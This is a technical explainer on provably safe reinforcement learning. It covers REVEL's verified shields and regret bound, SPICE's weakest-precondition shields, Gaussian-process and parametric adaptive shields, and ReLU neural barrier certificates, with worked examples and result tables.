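One could also write φ as a barrier function. For the interval [−1, 1], B(x) = |x| − 1 would do, and for a box, B would be the largest amount by which any variable exceeds its limits. A computer can check that one box lies inside another just by comparing their limits, so REVEL's test of all possible next states takes little computation. But a polynomial barrier can follow a curved boundary, such as the car's v²/10 = d, which boxes can only approximate in steps.

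### The training cycle

REVEL's training repeats three steps: lifting, updating and projection. Together they are a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method that makes updates in a space where gradients are easy to compute, then maps the result back to the set of permitted solutions. In REVEL, the permitted solutions are backup controllers simple enough to verify. An earlier framework, Propel, used this method to learn short programs but did not address safety.

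Lifting trains a network to imitate the current backup. REVEL does this with DAgger, which lets the network act and records what the backup would have done in the states the network reaches. An imperfect copy can't make the system unsafe, because the backup and φ stay in place and the combined controller treats the copy like any other network. A conference reviewer of the paper had raised this concern and later considered it fully resolved.

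The update step is ordinary reinforcement learning with the shield active. It estimates how small changes in the network's weights would affect the reward, then adjusts the weights accordingly, leaving the backup and its invariant set unchanged.

Projection then searches for the verified backup that behaves most like the improved combined controller, and computes a new φ for it. It measures the difference between controllers with a Bregman divergence, a generalisation of squared distance. Since the new φ also contains every initial state, the system can safely switch to the new shield at the start of the next episode.

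The new backup can make better progress when it intervenes, and its invariant set may allow actions that the old one excluded. But projection selects the backup for its resemblance to the network, not for the size of φ, so a new shield can be stricter than the old one in some states. As written, the cycle also replaces the network with an imitation of the backup at each lifting step. This discards any skill that the simpler backup could not express, and the network has to learn it again in the next update.

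### How projection keeps the backup safe

REVEL's backup is a list of linear controllers, each used in one region of the state space. Flat boundaries separate the regions, so the backup is a chain of if-then-else rules, much like the 2019 program of Zhu and colleagues but without polynomial conditions.

Projection starts from the existing backup, picks one region by a rule of thumb and cuts it in two with a randomly sampled plane. It then trains a separate linear controller for each half to imitate the network, starting from the region's old controller. After a fixed number of attempts, REVEL keeps the backup that imitates the network best. If no attempt improves on the old backup, REVEL keeps using it, so the system still has a proved shield.

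The difficult part is changing a controller's coefficients without making it unsafe. Before every imitation step, REVEL computes a box of coefficients in which every controller is provably safe. It starts with a box large enough to contain any result the next step could produce. It then searches the box for unsafe controllers and trims it to exclude each one it finds, until abstract interpretation proves the entire remaining box safe. Then REVEL takes the imitation step. If the new coefficients fall outside the box, REVEL moves them to the nearest point inside.

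In the lane example, the controller has a single coefficient, k. Suppose k is currently 0.3 and one imitation step can change it by at most 0.2, so the box starts as [0.1, 0.5]. The search finds that k = 0.1 is unsafe, because a steady wind of 0.2 m per step would push a vehicle that starts at 1 m past the limit of 1.5 m in seven steps. REVEL might then trim the box to [0.2, 0.5]. For every k in this range, 1 − k lies between 0.5 and 0.8, so the next x lies within

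[−0.8, 0.8] + [−0.2, 0.2] = [−1, 1].

This one calculation proves every controller in the box safe. If the imitation step gives k = 0.15, REVEL moves it back to 0.2. A controller with k = 0.15 would have been safe, since the wind could never push the vehicle beyond 1.33 m. But the interval [−1, 1] is too small for the proof to show this. If the step gives k = 0.45, REVEL keeps that value. The next box is then [0.25, 0.65], which passes without trimming.

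Anderson and colleagues note that computing all the safe coefficients in advance would be intractable. REVEL instead recomputes a small box of coefficients at every step, so it only has to verify coefficients near the path the search takes. Over many steps, the coefficients can still move far from where they started.

### The regret bound

A controller's regret is the extra cost it incurs compared with the best one available. Let J be the expected cost of a controller, which is the negative of its reward, and let b₁, …, b_T be the backups that REVEL produces over T cycles. If b* is the best safe backup of the permitted form, the theorem states that

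E[(1/T) Σ J(bₜ)] − J(b*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ).

The left side is the average regret of the backups, and the O means that it is at most a constant times the expression in brackets. The quantities on the right measure different sources of error:

- σ² is the variance of the gradient estimates, which come from a limited number of runs.
- ε is the error made in projection.
- β is the bias in the gradient estimates, the part of their error that would remain on average over many samples.
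- L limits how quickly the gradient of the cost can change from one controller to another.
- ζ is an upper bound on the probability that the shield intervenes at a given step.

The term Lζ accounts for the information lost to the learning algorithm when the shield intervenes. When the backup acts, the action does not depend on the network's weights, so that step contributes nothing to the gradient. If the shield intervenes half the time, half of the experience is missing from the gradient, and it comes from the states where the network most needs correcting.

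The proof in the thesis does not quite establish this term. It bounds the gap between the true gradient and the network's gradient by a constant plus a part proportional to ζ, then drops the constant, which would remain even if the shield never intervened. A shorter argument fixes this. The gap is exactly the part of the average that comes from interventions, so if the averaged quantity never exceeds some size M, as the proof in effect already assumes, the gap is at most Mζ.

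Convexity is a harder assumption to accept. It requires a blend of two controllers to perform at least as well as the corresponding weighted average of their performances. One of REVEL's own test tasks suggests why this can fail. A robot starts at the lower left and has to reach the upper right, with an unsafe square in between. It can go up and then right, or right and then up, and both routes are equally good. A controller that averages the two sets of actions heads diagonally for the square and the shield has to stop it, so it performs worse than either of the original controllers.

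The theorem also assumes that β has a limit but gives no way to measure it. Since β does not shrink as T grows, a biased gradient estimate can keep the backups permanently worse than the best one. The theorem does not show that interventions become rarer during training either, because it takes ζ as given. The part that does shrink did not shrink far in the experiments, because REVEL built only five new shields in each one and √(1/5) is about 0.45.

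The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why interventions slow learning than for predicting how good the result will be. It also covers only the backups, while the controller that runs the machine combines a backup with a network. These limitations do not affect safety, which follows from the rule for the combined controller and needs no assumption about cost.

### Results on ten tasks

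The researchers compared REVEL with two standard learning algorithms and with a version of REVEL that kept its first shield throughout. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) has no safety mechanism, so they subtracted a penalty from its reward for each violation. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is designed to keep the expected number of violations below a limit.

Every method ran five times on each of ten simulated tasks. The table gives average violations per training run for the two standard algorithms, and the time that REVEL spent on its network and its shields:

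| Task | What the controller must avoid | DDPG violations | CPO violations | Network updates | Shield updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Going over the hill behind it | 0 | 3.6 | 1,900 s | 5,315 s |
| Road | Exceeding the speed limit | 0 | 0 | 954 s | 9,401 s |
| Road, two dimensions | Exceeding the speed limit | 113.4 | 70.8 | 1,015 s | 19,492 s |
| Noisy road | Exceeding the speed limit | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 962 s | 12,793 s |
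| Noisy road, two dimensions | Exceeding the speed limit | 107.4 | 0 | 935 s | 25,514 s |
| Obstacle beside the route | Entering the unsafe area | 12.4 | 1.0 | 4,332 s | 27,818 s |
| Obstacle on the route | Entering the unsafe area | 96.0 | 118.6 | 4,365 s | 21,661 s |
| Pendulum | Swinging too fast | 92.4 | 9,906.0 | 1,292 s | 113 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | Hitting the car ahead | 4.0 | 673.0 | 1,097 s | 56 s |
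| Car racing | Entering the area inside the lap | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 4,361 s | 15,892 s |

DDPG and CPO each violated the specification on eight of the ten tasks. CPO was much safer than DDPG on the racing task but much less safe on the pendulum, so an engineer could not have relied on either. REVEL's controllers are proven to have no violations on any of the ten tasks, assuming the dynamics models hold.

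This safety came with little loss of performance. REVEL did about as well as DDPG or better on seven tasks, and better than CPO on four. It beat the fixed shield on four tasks, by a wide margin on the mountain car and the noisy road. On the other six, updating the shield did not improve performance.

Sample runs show how a better backup changes behaviour. When the obstacle was on the route, the path under the fixed shield bent sharply where the shield took over from the network, whereas REVEL's path curved smoothly around the unsafe area. In the cruise-control task, the controller had to follow another car as closely as possible while that car sped up and braked at random. The controller with the fixed shield slowed down earliest and lost reward. DDPG and CPO braked too late or too gently and crashed. REVEL closed the gap faster than the fixed shield allowed and still avoided a collision.

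On the eight slower tasks, REVEL spent an average of 87 per cent of its computing time building shields. For the noisy road in two dimensions, building five new shields took about seven hours, or 85 minutes each, while training the network took 16 minutes. On the pendulum and cruise-control tasks, which have simpler specifications, shield updates took less than a tenth of the time. An engineer who already has a reasonable backup might well try a fixed shield first.

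### What a person has to supply

For each task, the researchers wrote a worst-case model by hand. The model had to be piecewise linear for verification to be feasible, so they enclosed curved functions such as the sine between straight lines. For angles η from 0 to 90 degrees, measured in radians, one such pair is

2η/π ≤ sin η ≤ η.

A proof that holds for every value between the lines also holds for the true sine. This is sounder than the Taylor approximation that Zhu and colleagues used in 2019, which has no error bound, but it can be very conservative. At 90 degrees, these two lines allow any value from 1 to 1.57, although the sine is exactly 1. Using more, shorter lines narrows this range but gives the verifier more cases to check.

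One reviewer called the assumption that such a model is available "very unrealistic on real-world problems". Even when an engineer can write one, it must be pessimistic enough for the worst conditions, and it stays that pessimistic in good ones. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) addresses this with a proof that covers a range of values for an unknown quantity and a shield that narrows the range as measurements arrive. For example, the shield could start with an assumed braking deceleration of only 4 m/s², then let the car brake later once measurements support 5 m/s². In *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022), Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig learn the model from data instead, but their guarantee is only probabilistic.

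A person also has to provide the first backup and a proof that it is safe. This may be easy for a car that can stop, but is much harder for an aircraft that has to keep moving or a robot that has to keep its balance. REVEL can improve a poor backup but has no method for finding the first one.

The guarantee in the experiments was also weaker than the definition of φ suggests. For each task, REVEL proved only that the system would stay safe for a fixed number of steps after being in φ. Each network action that the shield accepts puts the system back in φ and restarts the count. If the shield intervenes for more steps in a row than that, the proof no longer covers the backup's actions. This can't happen during training if the fixed number of steps is as long as a training episode, but a machine in service may run for much longer.

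The number of state variables is also a limit, because REVEL divides the state space into regions. Cutting each variable's range just once gives 1,024 regions for ten variables and about a million for twenty. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026), which two of REVEL's designers co-wrote, describes methods of this kind as intractable above about ten dimensions.

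### Backups that keep moving towards the goal

REVEL retrains its backup so that relying on it reduces performance less. Isil Dillig, another of REVEL's designers, later worked on *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024), which plans a new response at each intervention. The method builds on model predictive shielding, which Bastani introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019).

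A model predictive shield checks each action at runtime instead of computing an invariant set in advance. When the network proposes an action, the shield simulates it, followed by a fixed number of steps under the backup. It accepts the action if the simulation ends safely in an equilibrium, such as standing still. A state is recoverable if the backup can safely reach an equilibrium from it within that number of steps. The recoverable states form an invariant set under the backup, but the shield only tests whether individual states belong to it. It can therefore handle systems with many variables, and the backup can be any controller, even one trained by reinforcement learning.

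The weakness is that such a backup usually just stops. A robot whose network steers towards an obstacle brakes in front of it, and may then repeat the same attempt indefinitely. Banerjee and colleagues therefore add a planner that looks for a safe action that also makes progress. It searches for the sequence of actions that maximises

R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where Rᵢ is the reward at step i, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and Q is the learned estimate of all the reward that follows. Every state in the plan has to be recoverable. The shield carries out only the first action and then returns to the network's next proposal. If the planner finds nothing, the original backup acts, so the safety proof is unchanged.

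Q lets a short plan account for distant consequences. In one illustration, a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, but a puddle that would reduce its reward lies on the right, beyond the planning horizon. The planner chooses the left because Q is lower on the right. Each intervention also adds a large penalty to the training data, so the network learns to avoid triggering the shield, much as the penalty in CBF-RL reduced a robot's dependence on its filter.

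Banerjee and colleagues prove that the reward lost through each intervention is at most 2eγⁿ plus the planner's search error, where e is the largest error in Q at the end of the plan. The first term shrinks exponentially with the plan length n, but slowly if γ is close to 1. With a typical γ of 0.99 and the experiments' five-step plans, γⁿ is still 0.95. A more accurate Q would reduce the bound far more than a few extra steps of planning. The bound compares the plan with the best possible behaviour, which the planner can match only if that behaviour stays within recoverable states.

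The experiments included eight tasks with moving obstacles. The new shield intervened 21 times per episode on average, compared with 90 for ordinary model predictive shielding. The difference was largest in a task where a robot had to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls. The ordinary shield kept pushing the robot back out of the first opening, so most of its networks never learned to get through, and their average return was −0.9. With the planner, the average return was 13.0.

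Banerjee and colleagues tested REVEL on only five tasks, all with static surroundings, because writing a worst-case model for the moving obstacles would have been too difficult. When an obstacle blocked the route, REVEL's shield intervened 33.8 times per episode. Those episodes lasted at most 200 steps, so ζ was at least 17 per cent, a level associated with poor learning under the regret bound. The planning shield never intervened on the five tasks and earned more reward than REVEL on all of them. However, the comparison used different reward functions from those of REVEL's designers, so it does not show how REVEL performs in its original setting.

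The planning shield also loses REVEL's protection against disturbances. It simulates a single future and assumes its model is perfect, so an unexpected gust could carry the system out of the recoverable states. Planning took 0.4 seconds per intervention in unoptimised Python, too slow for a controller that must act ten times a second.

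## Anderson and colleagues, 2023: shields computed from a learned model

REVEL can shield a network throughout training, but an engineer first has to write a worst-case model of the dynamics by hand. Anderson and colleagues remove that requirement in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*. Their system, SPICE (symbolic preconditions for constrained exploration), learns a model from recorded transitions and uses it to train and shield the network.

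The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. SPICE has no invariant set or verified backup controller. It checks safety only a few steps ahead, and its proof holds only with the probability that the learned model is accurate. The first round of data collection has no shield because there is no model yet to check actions against.

### Weakest preconditions

SPICE's central idea is the weakest precondition, which comes from computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's work on program correctness. A program's weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on its input that guarantees some requirement on its output. If a program returns x + 1 and the output must be positive, the weakest precondition is x > −1. The condition x > 5 would also guarantee a positive output, but rule out many harmless inputs.

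In SPICE, the program is the dynamics model, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. If the next state has to be safe, the weakest precondition is a condition on the current state and action. Each repetition of the calculation carries the requirement back one more step, so after H repetitions it is a condition on the current state and the next H actions. The sensors measure the current state, so only the actions are unknown.

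### How SPICE chooses an action

In each round of training, the network controls the real system for ten episodes under the shield. SPICE adds the new transitions to its data and fits a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The network then trains on 70 simulated episodes inside the model, where mistakes do no damage. A one-step model can learn from safe runs, without the examples of failure that a neural network needs to predict danger directly.

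At every real time step, the shield first approximates the model near the current state by a linear formula with an error term:

s′ = As + Ba + c + Δ,

where each entry of Δ lies between −ε and ε. The bound ε has to cover every state the system could reach during the look-ahead. Suppose air resistance slows a car by 0.01v² m/s². Near 10 m/s, the straight line 0.2v − 1 approximates this curve with an error of 0.01(v − 10)². If the speed can change by 0.5 m/s per step, the error is at most about 0.06 m/s² over five steps, but it can reach 1 m/s² over twenty.

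The shield then works backwards from the requirement that all H future states be safe, replacing each future state with the linear formula and giving Δ its most harmful value. Because every expression is linear, this produces linear inequalities in the H actions. A quadratic program finds a sequence of actions that satisfies these inequalities while keeping the first action as close as possible to the network's proposal. The system carries out only that first action, and the shield plans again at the next step.

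This works directly if the safe region is convex. The space around an obstacle is not, so SPICE describes it as a union of convex pieces, such as the four overlapping regions a robot can occupy outside a square obstacle. Over five steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to assign a piece to each step. To avoid checking them all, SPICE requires the robot to stay in the same piece for the whole look-ahead, which leaves four quadratic programs to solve. This excludes some safe plans, but the robot can still switch pieces at the corners, where they overlap.

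### The speed-limit example

The paper illustrates the calculation with a car that has to reach the end of a road quickly without exceeding a speed of 1. Its speed follows

v′ = v + 0.1a + e,

where the error e lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The car's current speed is 0.9, and the shield looks two steps ahead.

After one step, the speed is at most 0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01. Keeping this at or below 1 requires

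a₀ ≤ 0.9.

After two steps, the errors can add up to 0.02, so the speed is at most 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁. This requires

a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8.

If the network proposes a₀ = 1, the paper gives 0.8 as the nearest safe action. That is correct only if a₁ cannot be negative, meaning the car cannot brake. If the car can brake, the nearest safe action is 0.9, followed by braking at 0.1 or more. The paper's diagram shows only the triangle where both accelerations are positive, but the text does not state this restriction.

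### The probability of staying safe

Let δ be the largest probability, over all states and actions, that the true next state differs from the model's prediction by more than the allowed error. As with VELM, i predictions in a row are then all within that error with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ. If the shield also always finds a plan, the system is safe for i steps with at least that probability.

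With δ = 0.001, this is 99.5 per cent over five steps and about 90 per cent over 100. Over 10,000 steps, which for many tasks is a small fraction of a training run, it is less than 0.01 per cent. These are lower bounds, since a bad prediction far from danger does no harm.

An engineer usually needs the reverse calculation, from a tolerable probability of failure p to the accuracy the model must have. Setting (1 − δ)ᴴ ≥ 1 − p gives

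δ ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^(1/H).

For p = 0.01 and H = 5, the model may exceed its error bound on at most 0.2 per cent of steps. The paper gives this limit as 1 − (1 − p)/e^(H−1), which does not follow from its theorem. For the same p and H, that formula would allow the model to exceed the bound on 98 per cent of steps, and the theorem would then guarantee safety with a probability of only about two in a billion. The published limit also becomes looser as H grows, although a longer run needs a more accurate model.

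The theorem also assumes that δ holds in every state, including states the system has never visited. A model fitted to recorded transitions can be accurate on its data but badly wrong in other states, and a network that is still exploring is likely to reach them.

### When no safe action remains

The paper's main text states the theorem for any safe starting state. This is too broad because a crash is already certain from some of those states. The appendix therefore adds an assumption called realizable safety, which requires that some sequence of actions exist along which the shield can always find a plan.

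This still leaves a gap, because the shield need not choose that sequence. Suppose the car in the speed-limit example cannot brake. From a speed of 0.9, it could coast, and the shield would find a plan at each of the next two steps. But the network outputs a command to accelerate, and the shield permits an acceleration of 0.8. With the worst-case error, the speed rises to 0.99. Two more steps could then add 0.02 even if the car coasts, so no plan keeps it within the limit, even though the shield has followed its own rule.

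One repair is to store the previous plan and carry out the rest of it when no new plan exists. That would protect the system only until the old plan ends.

The same weakness is more serious for a car approaching a wall. Suppose SPICE has a perfect model of the car, which brakes at 5 m/s², and looks ahead five steps of 0.1 seconds each. At 13.8 m/s, it lets the car coast until the wall is about 6.5 m away. The car needs 19 m to stop, so it hits the wall at more than 11 m/s. An invariant set rules this out because, from every state in the set, some action keeps the system inside it.

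A longer look-ahead horizon improves safety only up to a point. Anderson and colleagues found that safety was usually poor with a horizon of one step, because the system easily reaches states with no safe action. But on several tasks, very long horizons also led to more violations, because errors in the model accumulate until no plan satisfies the inequalities.

Part of this problem arises because SPICE looks for one fixed sequence of actions that works whatever the errors turn out to be, whereas a real controller can respond to each error after it happens. In the earlier lane example, steering back half the distance at every step keeps the vehicle safe forever. But under a fixed sequence, the wind can shift the vehicle by 1.6 m in either direction over eight steps, which is more than the 1.5 m limit, so no starting point has a fixed sequence of eight actions that is guaranteed to be safe.

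When SPICE finds no plan, it uses a simple backup controller that nobody has proved safe. Anderson and colleagues chose a five-step horizon for all their tasks. Ambadkar and colleagues later combined a learned linear model with a control barrier function that covers several steps.

### Violations during training

Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on REVEL's ten tasks. They compared it with CPO, as in the REVEL experiments, and with a shield that uses a neural network, called a critic, to predict the long-term danger of each action. The code for the original critic method was not available, so they wrote their own version and kept the rest of the system the same. The table gives the violations during training:

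| Task | CPO | Learned critic | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road, two dimensions | 103 | 64 | 41 |
| Noisy road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle beside the route | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle on the route | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
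| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |

The paper reports that violations fell by an average of 89 per cent against CPO and 73 per cent against the learned critic. These averages are based on geometric means of the ratios on the eight tasks where violations occurred. Most of the reduction against the critic comes from two tasks, the mountain car and the obstacle beside the route, and without them the average falls to about 8 per cent. Adding up all the violations instead gives reductions of 66 per cent against CPO and 44 per cent against the critic.

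SPICE had more violations than the critic on three tasks. Anderson and colleagues suggest this is because the linear approximation can be inaccurate and because a critic can learn to predict failures more than five steps ahead. On most tasks, SPICE earned almost as much reward as CPO and about as much as the critic.

REVEL, which was given hand-written models, had no violations on the same tasks. SPICE had more than a thousand violations on each of three tasks, so an engineer could use it in a simulator or on a robot that can survive a fall, but not where a single failure is unacceptable. The counts for CPO are not comparable between the two papers. CPO averaged 3.6 violations on the mountain car in the REVEL experiments.

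### A learned model with an invariant set

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) combines a learned model with an invariant set. The model is a Gaussian process, as in the filter of Cheng and colleagues, so each prediction has a known uncertainty, which is large where data are sparse. An engineer supplies a linear backup controller and a set that is invariant under it.

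As in model predictive shielding, the shield simulates the network's action followed by several steps under the backup. Because the model's predictions are uncertain, the simulation tracks a probability distribution over states instead of a single state. At each step, the shield computes an ellipsoid around the predicted state, large enough to contain nearly all of the distribution. It accepts the network's action if every ellipsoid avoids the unsafe states and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise, it uses the backup's action.

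The invariant set removes the weakness of SPICE's short look-ahead, because each accepted plan ends where the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. The chance of failure can still accumulate, since every accepted action relies on a new prediction. If each prediction fails with probability at most 0.0001, the chance of any failure over 200 steps is at most 2 per cent. To cover unlimited time, the shield can allow ever smaller failure probabilities whose sum stays below a fixed limit, but this makes it stricter the longer the system runs.

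Limiting the risk of each step does not by itself keep the total risk low. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, examine an earlier kind of shield that blocks an action only if it is much more dangerous than the safest alternative. If each of ten permitted actions adds a 2 per cent chance of failure, the total chance of failure is about 18 per cent.

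Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and never interfere with a controller that already meets it. In their example, the system moves at random to one of two equally likely states, each of which offers a harmless action and a fatal one. The permitted risk is 50 per cent. A controller that takes the fatal action in only one state is within the limit, but one that takes it in both always fails. The shield observes only the state that occurred, so it cannot tell the two controllers apart. To stay within the limit, it must block the fatal action in at least one state, which interferes with a controller that takes the fatal action only there.

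The ellipsoids in Goodall's method can be too small to support the stated bound. By default, they extend 3.82 standard deviations from the prediction, which covers about 99.99 per cent of a normal distribution for a single variable. For the cart-pole, which has four variables, they cover only 99.4 per cent, and covering 99.99 per cent would require about 4.85 standard deviations. The tolerance of 0.0001 per step therefore does not follow from the published check, which also has to succeed at every step of the simulated recovery.

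The method also assumes that the predicted distribution stays close to normal. In the obstacle tasks, the distribution failed a statistical test for symmetry at every step from the twelfth onwards. An alternative is to simulate many random outcomes, but confirming a tolerance of 0.0001 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 simulated runs for each action.

By the end of training, the shielded system had no violations on any of ten tasks, although some occurred early, before the model had enough data. On seven tasks, it earned at least as much reward as any other method that also had no violations. On the hardest task, a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield overrode the learned controller at every step and the robot stood still. This happened because the invariant set was so small that almost no state outside it counted as recoverable.

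Although the method learns the dynamics, the experiments depended on knowing them. For the cart-pole and mountain car, software computed the invariant set from the true equations. For the hopping robot, the set came from testing each candidate size with 256 simulated runs, which does not prove that the set is invariant.

### One proof for a family of models

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* keeps the invariant set and proves its invariance before the system runs. A person uses a theorem prover to show that the shield is safe for every model in a family, and measurements then narrow the family down.

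One example is a train that must stop before a given point. If the controller commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is

θu + φ,

where θ and φ are unknown constants. Let B be the strongest braking the controller can command. If θ is at least θ_min and φ is at most φ_max, full braking slows the train by at least

b = θ_min B − φ_max.

The train is safe if v²/(2b) is at most the distance to the stopping point. Suppose B is 1 m/s² and the initial limits are θ_min = 0.8 and φ_max = 0.2. The guaranteed deceleration b is then 0.6 m/s², so at 40 m/s the train has to start braking 1,333 m before the stopping point. If measurements raise θ_min to 0.95 and lower φ_max to 0.05, this braking distance falls to 889 m.

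The proof requires that better information never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. That holds here because tighter limits can only raise b. The shield can therefore update its limits while the train is moving, without a new proof.

The measurements contain random errors, so each new limit has some chance of being wrong. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, adding 4.75σ to the measured value gives an upper limit with at most a one-in-a-million chance of being too low. When σ is 0.1 m/s², this margin is 0.48 m/s² for a single measurement and 0.048 m/s² for an average of 100 independent measurements.

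The engineer sets a total budget for such failures, and each new limit uses up part of it. Once the budget is gone, the shield stops updating its limits but keeps enforcing the ones it has. If the true system belongs to the family, the probability that it stays safe forever is at least one minus the budget. In SPICE, by contrast, the risk grows with every step because each one relies on another uncertain prediction.

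A second network can learn how to use the budget, but it must choose which measurements to average without seeing their values. Otherwise it could take twenty readings and keep only the most favourable one, which would make the calculated probability wrong. The framework also forbids reusing a measurement in a later control cycle, because the system's behaviour by then may depend on it.

An unknown can also vary from place to place, as the slope of a railway track does. The designer assumes a maximum rate k at which its effect on acceleration changes along the track. Adding kx to a limit measured at one point gives a limit that holds x metres away. Nearby measurements are so more useful, but averaging many measurements reduces the noise. Small batches of measurements worked best on irregular tracks with accurate sensors, and large batches worked best on smooth tracks with noisy sensors. The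 learned strategy matched the best fixed strategy in both cases.

The experiments compared this adaptive shield with a fixed one and with no shield:

| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with the fixed shield | Reward with the adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly route | 110.7 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on irregular tracks | 102.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
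| Train on smooth tracks | 94.3 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot that must find a bridge in the dark | 325.7 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft that must avoid another aircraft | 987.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

No crashes occurred with either shield. The adaptive shield recovered much of the reward lost with the fixed one, and added at most 15 per cent to the training time. In the bridge task, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the crossing. The fixed shield did not use what the lamp revealed, so it could not let the robot cross.

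The drawback is that the designer has to choose the family of models, write the invariant and prove it. The framework generated 32 statements to prove across the case studies. The theorem prover could handle 27 automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

The paper criticises Gaussian-process methods because their guarantees depend on assumptions about the unknown function that are nearly impossible to check by experiment. It instead assumes a limit on how fast a slope changes, which is easier to check, for example against a survey of the track. But the chosen family can still be wrong. The train model treats θ as a constant, whereas real brakes can weaken as they heat up. A limit measured with cold brakes would be too optimistic on a long descent, and averaging more cold-brake measurements would not correct it.

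## Barrier functions that are themselves neural networks

Most of the safe regions described so far have simple shapes, such as a box, an ellipsoid or the inside of a polynomial curve. The full region in which a machine can stay safe is often more complicated, so a simple shape inside it leaves out many safe states.

The loss grows with the number of variables. Suppose each state variable may range from −1 to 1 and the whole box is invariant. An obvious polynomial for this box is x₁⁴ + … + xₙ⁴ − 1, but the region where it is negative has rounded corners. That region covers 93 per cent of the box with two variables and only 42 per cent with six. A higher-degree polynomial fills the corners better but needs many more coefficients.

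A neural network can represent the box exactly. The box is the set where the largest |xᵢ| is at most 1, and a network of ReLU units can compute this maximum. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). Since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), layers of these units can compute the largest of any number of linear expressions. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to use networks: sum-of-squares programming works only for polynomial dynamics. However, a sum-of-squares solver produces a proof together with B, whereas training produces only a candidate that still has to be verified.

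### Training on samples

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, turn the conditions for a barrier certificate into a training loss. They sample initial states, unsafe states and the state space as a whole, then minimise a weighted sum of three penalties:

- ReLU(B(s) + ε₁) at each sampled initial state
- ReLU(−B(s) + ε₂) at each sampled unsafe state
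- ReLU(dB/dt + ε₃) at each sampled state where |B(s)| ≤ ε₄

Each penalty is zero when its condition holds with a margin of at least ε. The third penalty applies in a narrow band around B = 0 because samples almost never fall exactly on B = 0. The equations of motion and the network's gradient give dB/dt directly, so training needs no simulated runs.

A loss of zero means that every sampled state satisfies the conditions, but it proves nothing about the states in between. For example, let every x from 0 to 1 be unsafe, with samples 0.1 apart. Three units are enough to produce this function:

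B(x) = 1 − 50[ReLU(x − 0.01) − 2ReLU(x − 0.05) + ReLU(x − 0.09)].

The function equals 1 at every sample, so the loss is zero for any ε₂ up to 1. But it equals −1 at x = 0.05, so the supposedly safe region contains an unsafe state.

Samples can support a proof if the checked quantity changes by at most L per unit of distance, every state lies within a distance r of some sample, and every sample passes the check by a margin larger than Lr. But this takes a dense grid. Zhao and colleagues used 256 values per variable for a car with two state variables, or 65,536 points. The same grid for six variables would have about 280 trillion points.

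They therefore pass the trained network to iSAT3, a solver that searches the whole state space for a violation. For the car, a network trained with ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ at zero reached zero loss but failed this check. After they raised ε₃ to 0.01 and continued training, the network passed. Four of their five test systems needed larger margins, the exception being the Duffing oscillator that Zhu and colleagues had used.

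### One linear piece at a time

Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning zero. An activation pattern lists which units are on. Within the region of states that share a pattern, the network reduces to one linear formula, however many layers it has. The graph of B therefore consists of flat pieces joined along their edges.

Take a network with two units:

B(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1.

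It has four activation patterns:

| Units that are on | Region | B in that region | Where B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 | x + y − 1 | The line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
| First only | x ≥ 0, y ≤ 0 | x − 1 | x = 1, y ≤ 0 |
| Second only | x ≤ 0, y ≥ 0 | y − 1 | y = 1, x ≤ 0 |
| Neither | x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | −1 | Nowhere |

Suppose that the system, under its controller, follows dx/dt = −2x + y and dy/dt = x − 2y. A continuous motion can leave the region B ≤ 0 only by crossing its boundary, so the verifier can ignore the last row. It checks dB/dt on the other three:

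- With both units on, dB/dt = dx/dt + dy/dt = −x − y, which is −1 everywhere on the line.
- With only the first on, dB/dt = dx/dt = −2 + y, which is at most −2.
- With only the second on, dB/dt = dy/dt = x − 2, which is also at most −2.

The region is therefore invariant. B is at most −0.2 when x and y are both between −0.4 and 0.4, and above 0.5 whenever x or y exceeds 1.5. If these are the initial and unsafe states, the certificate is complete.

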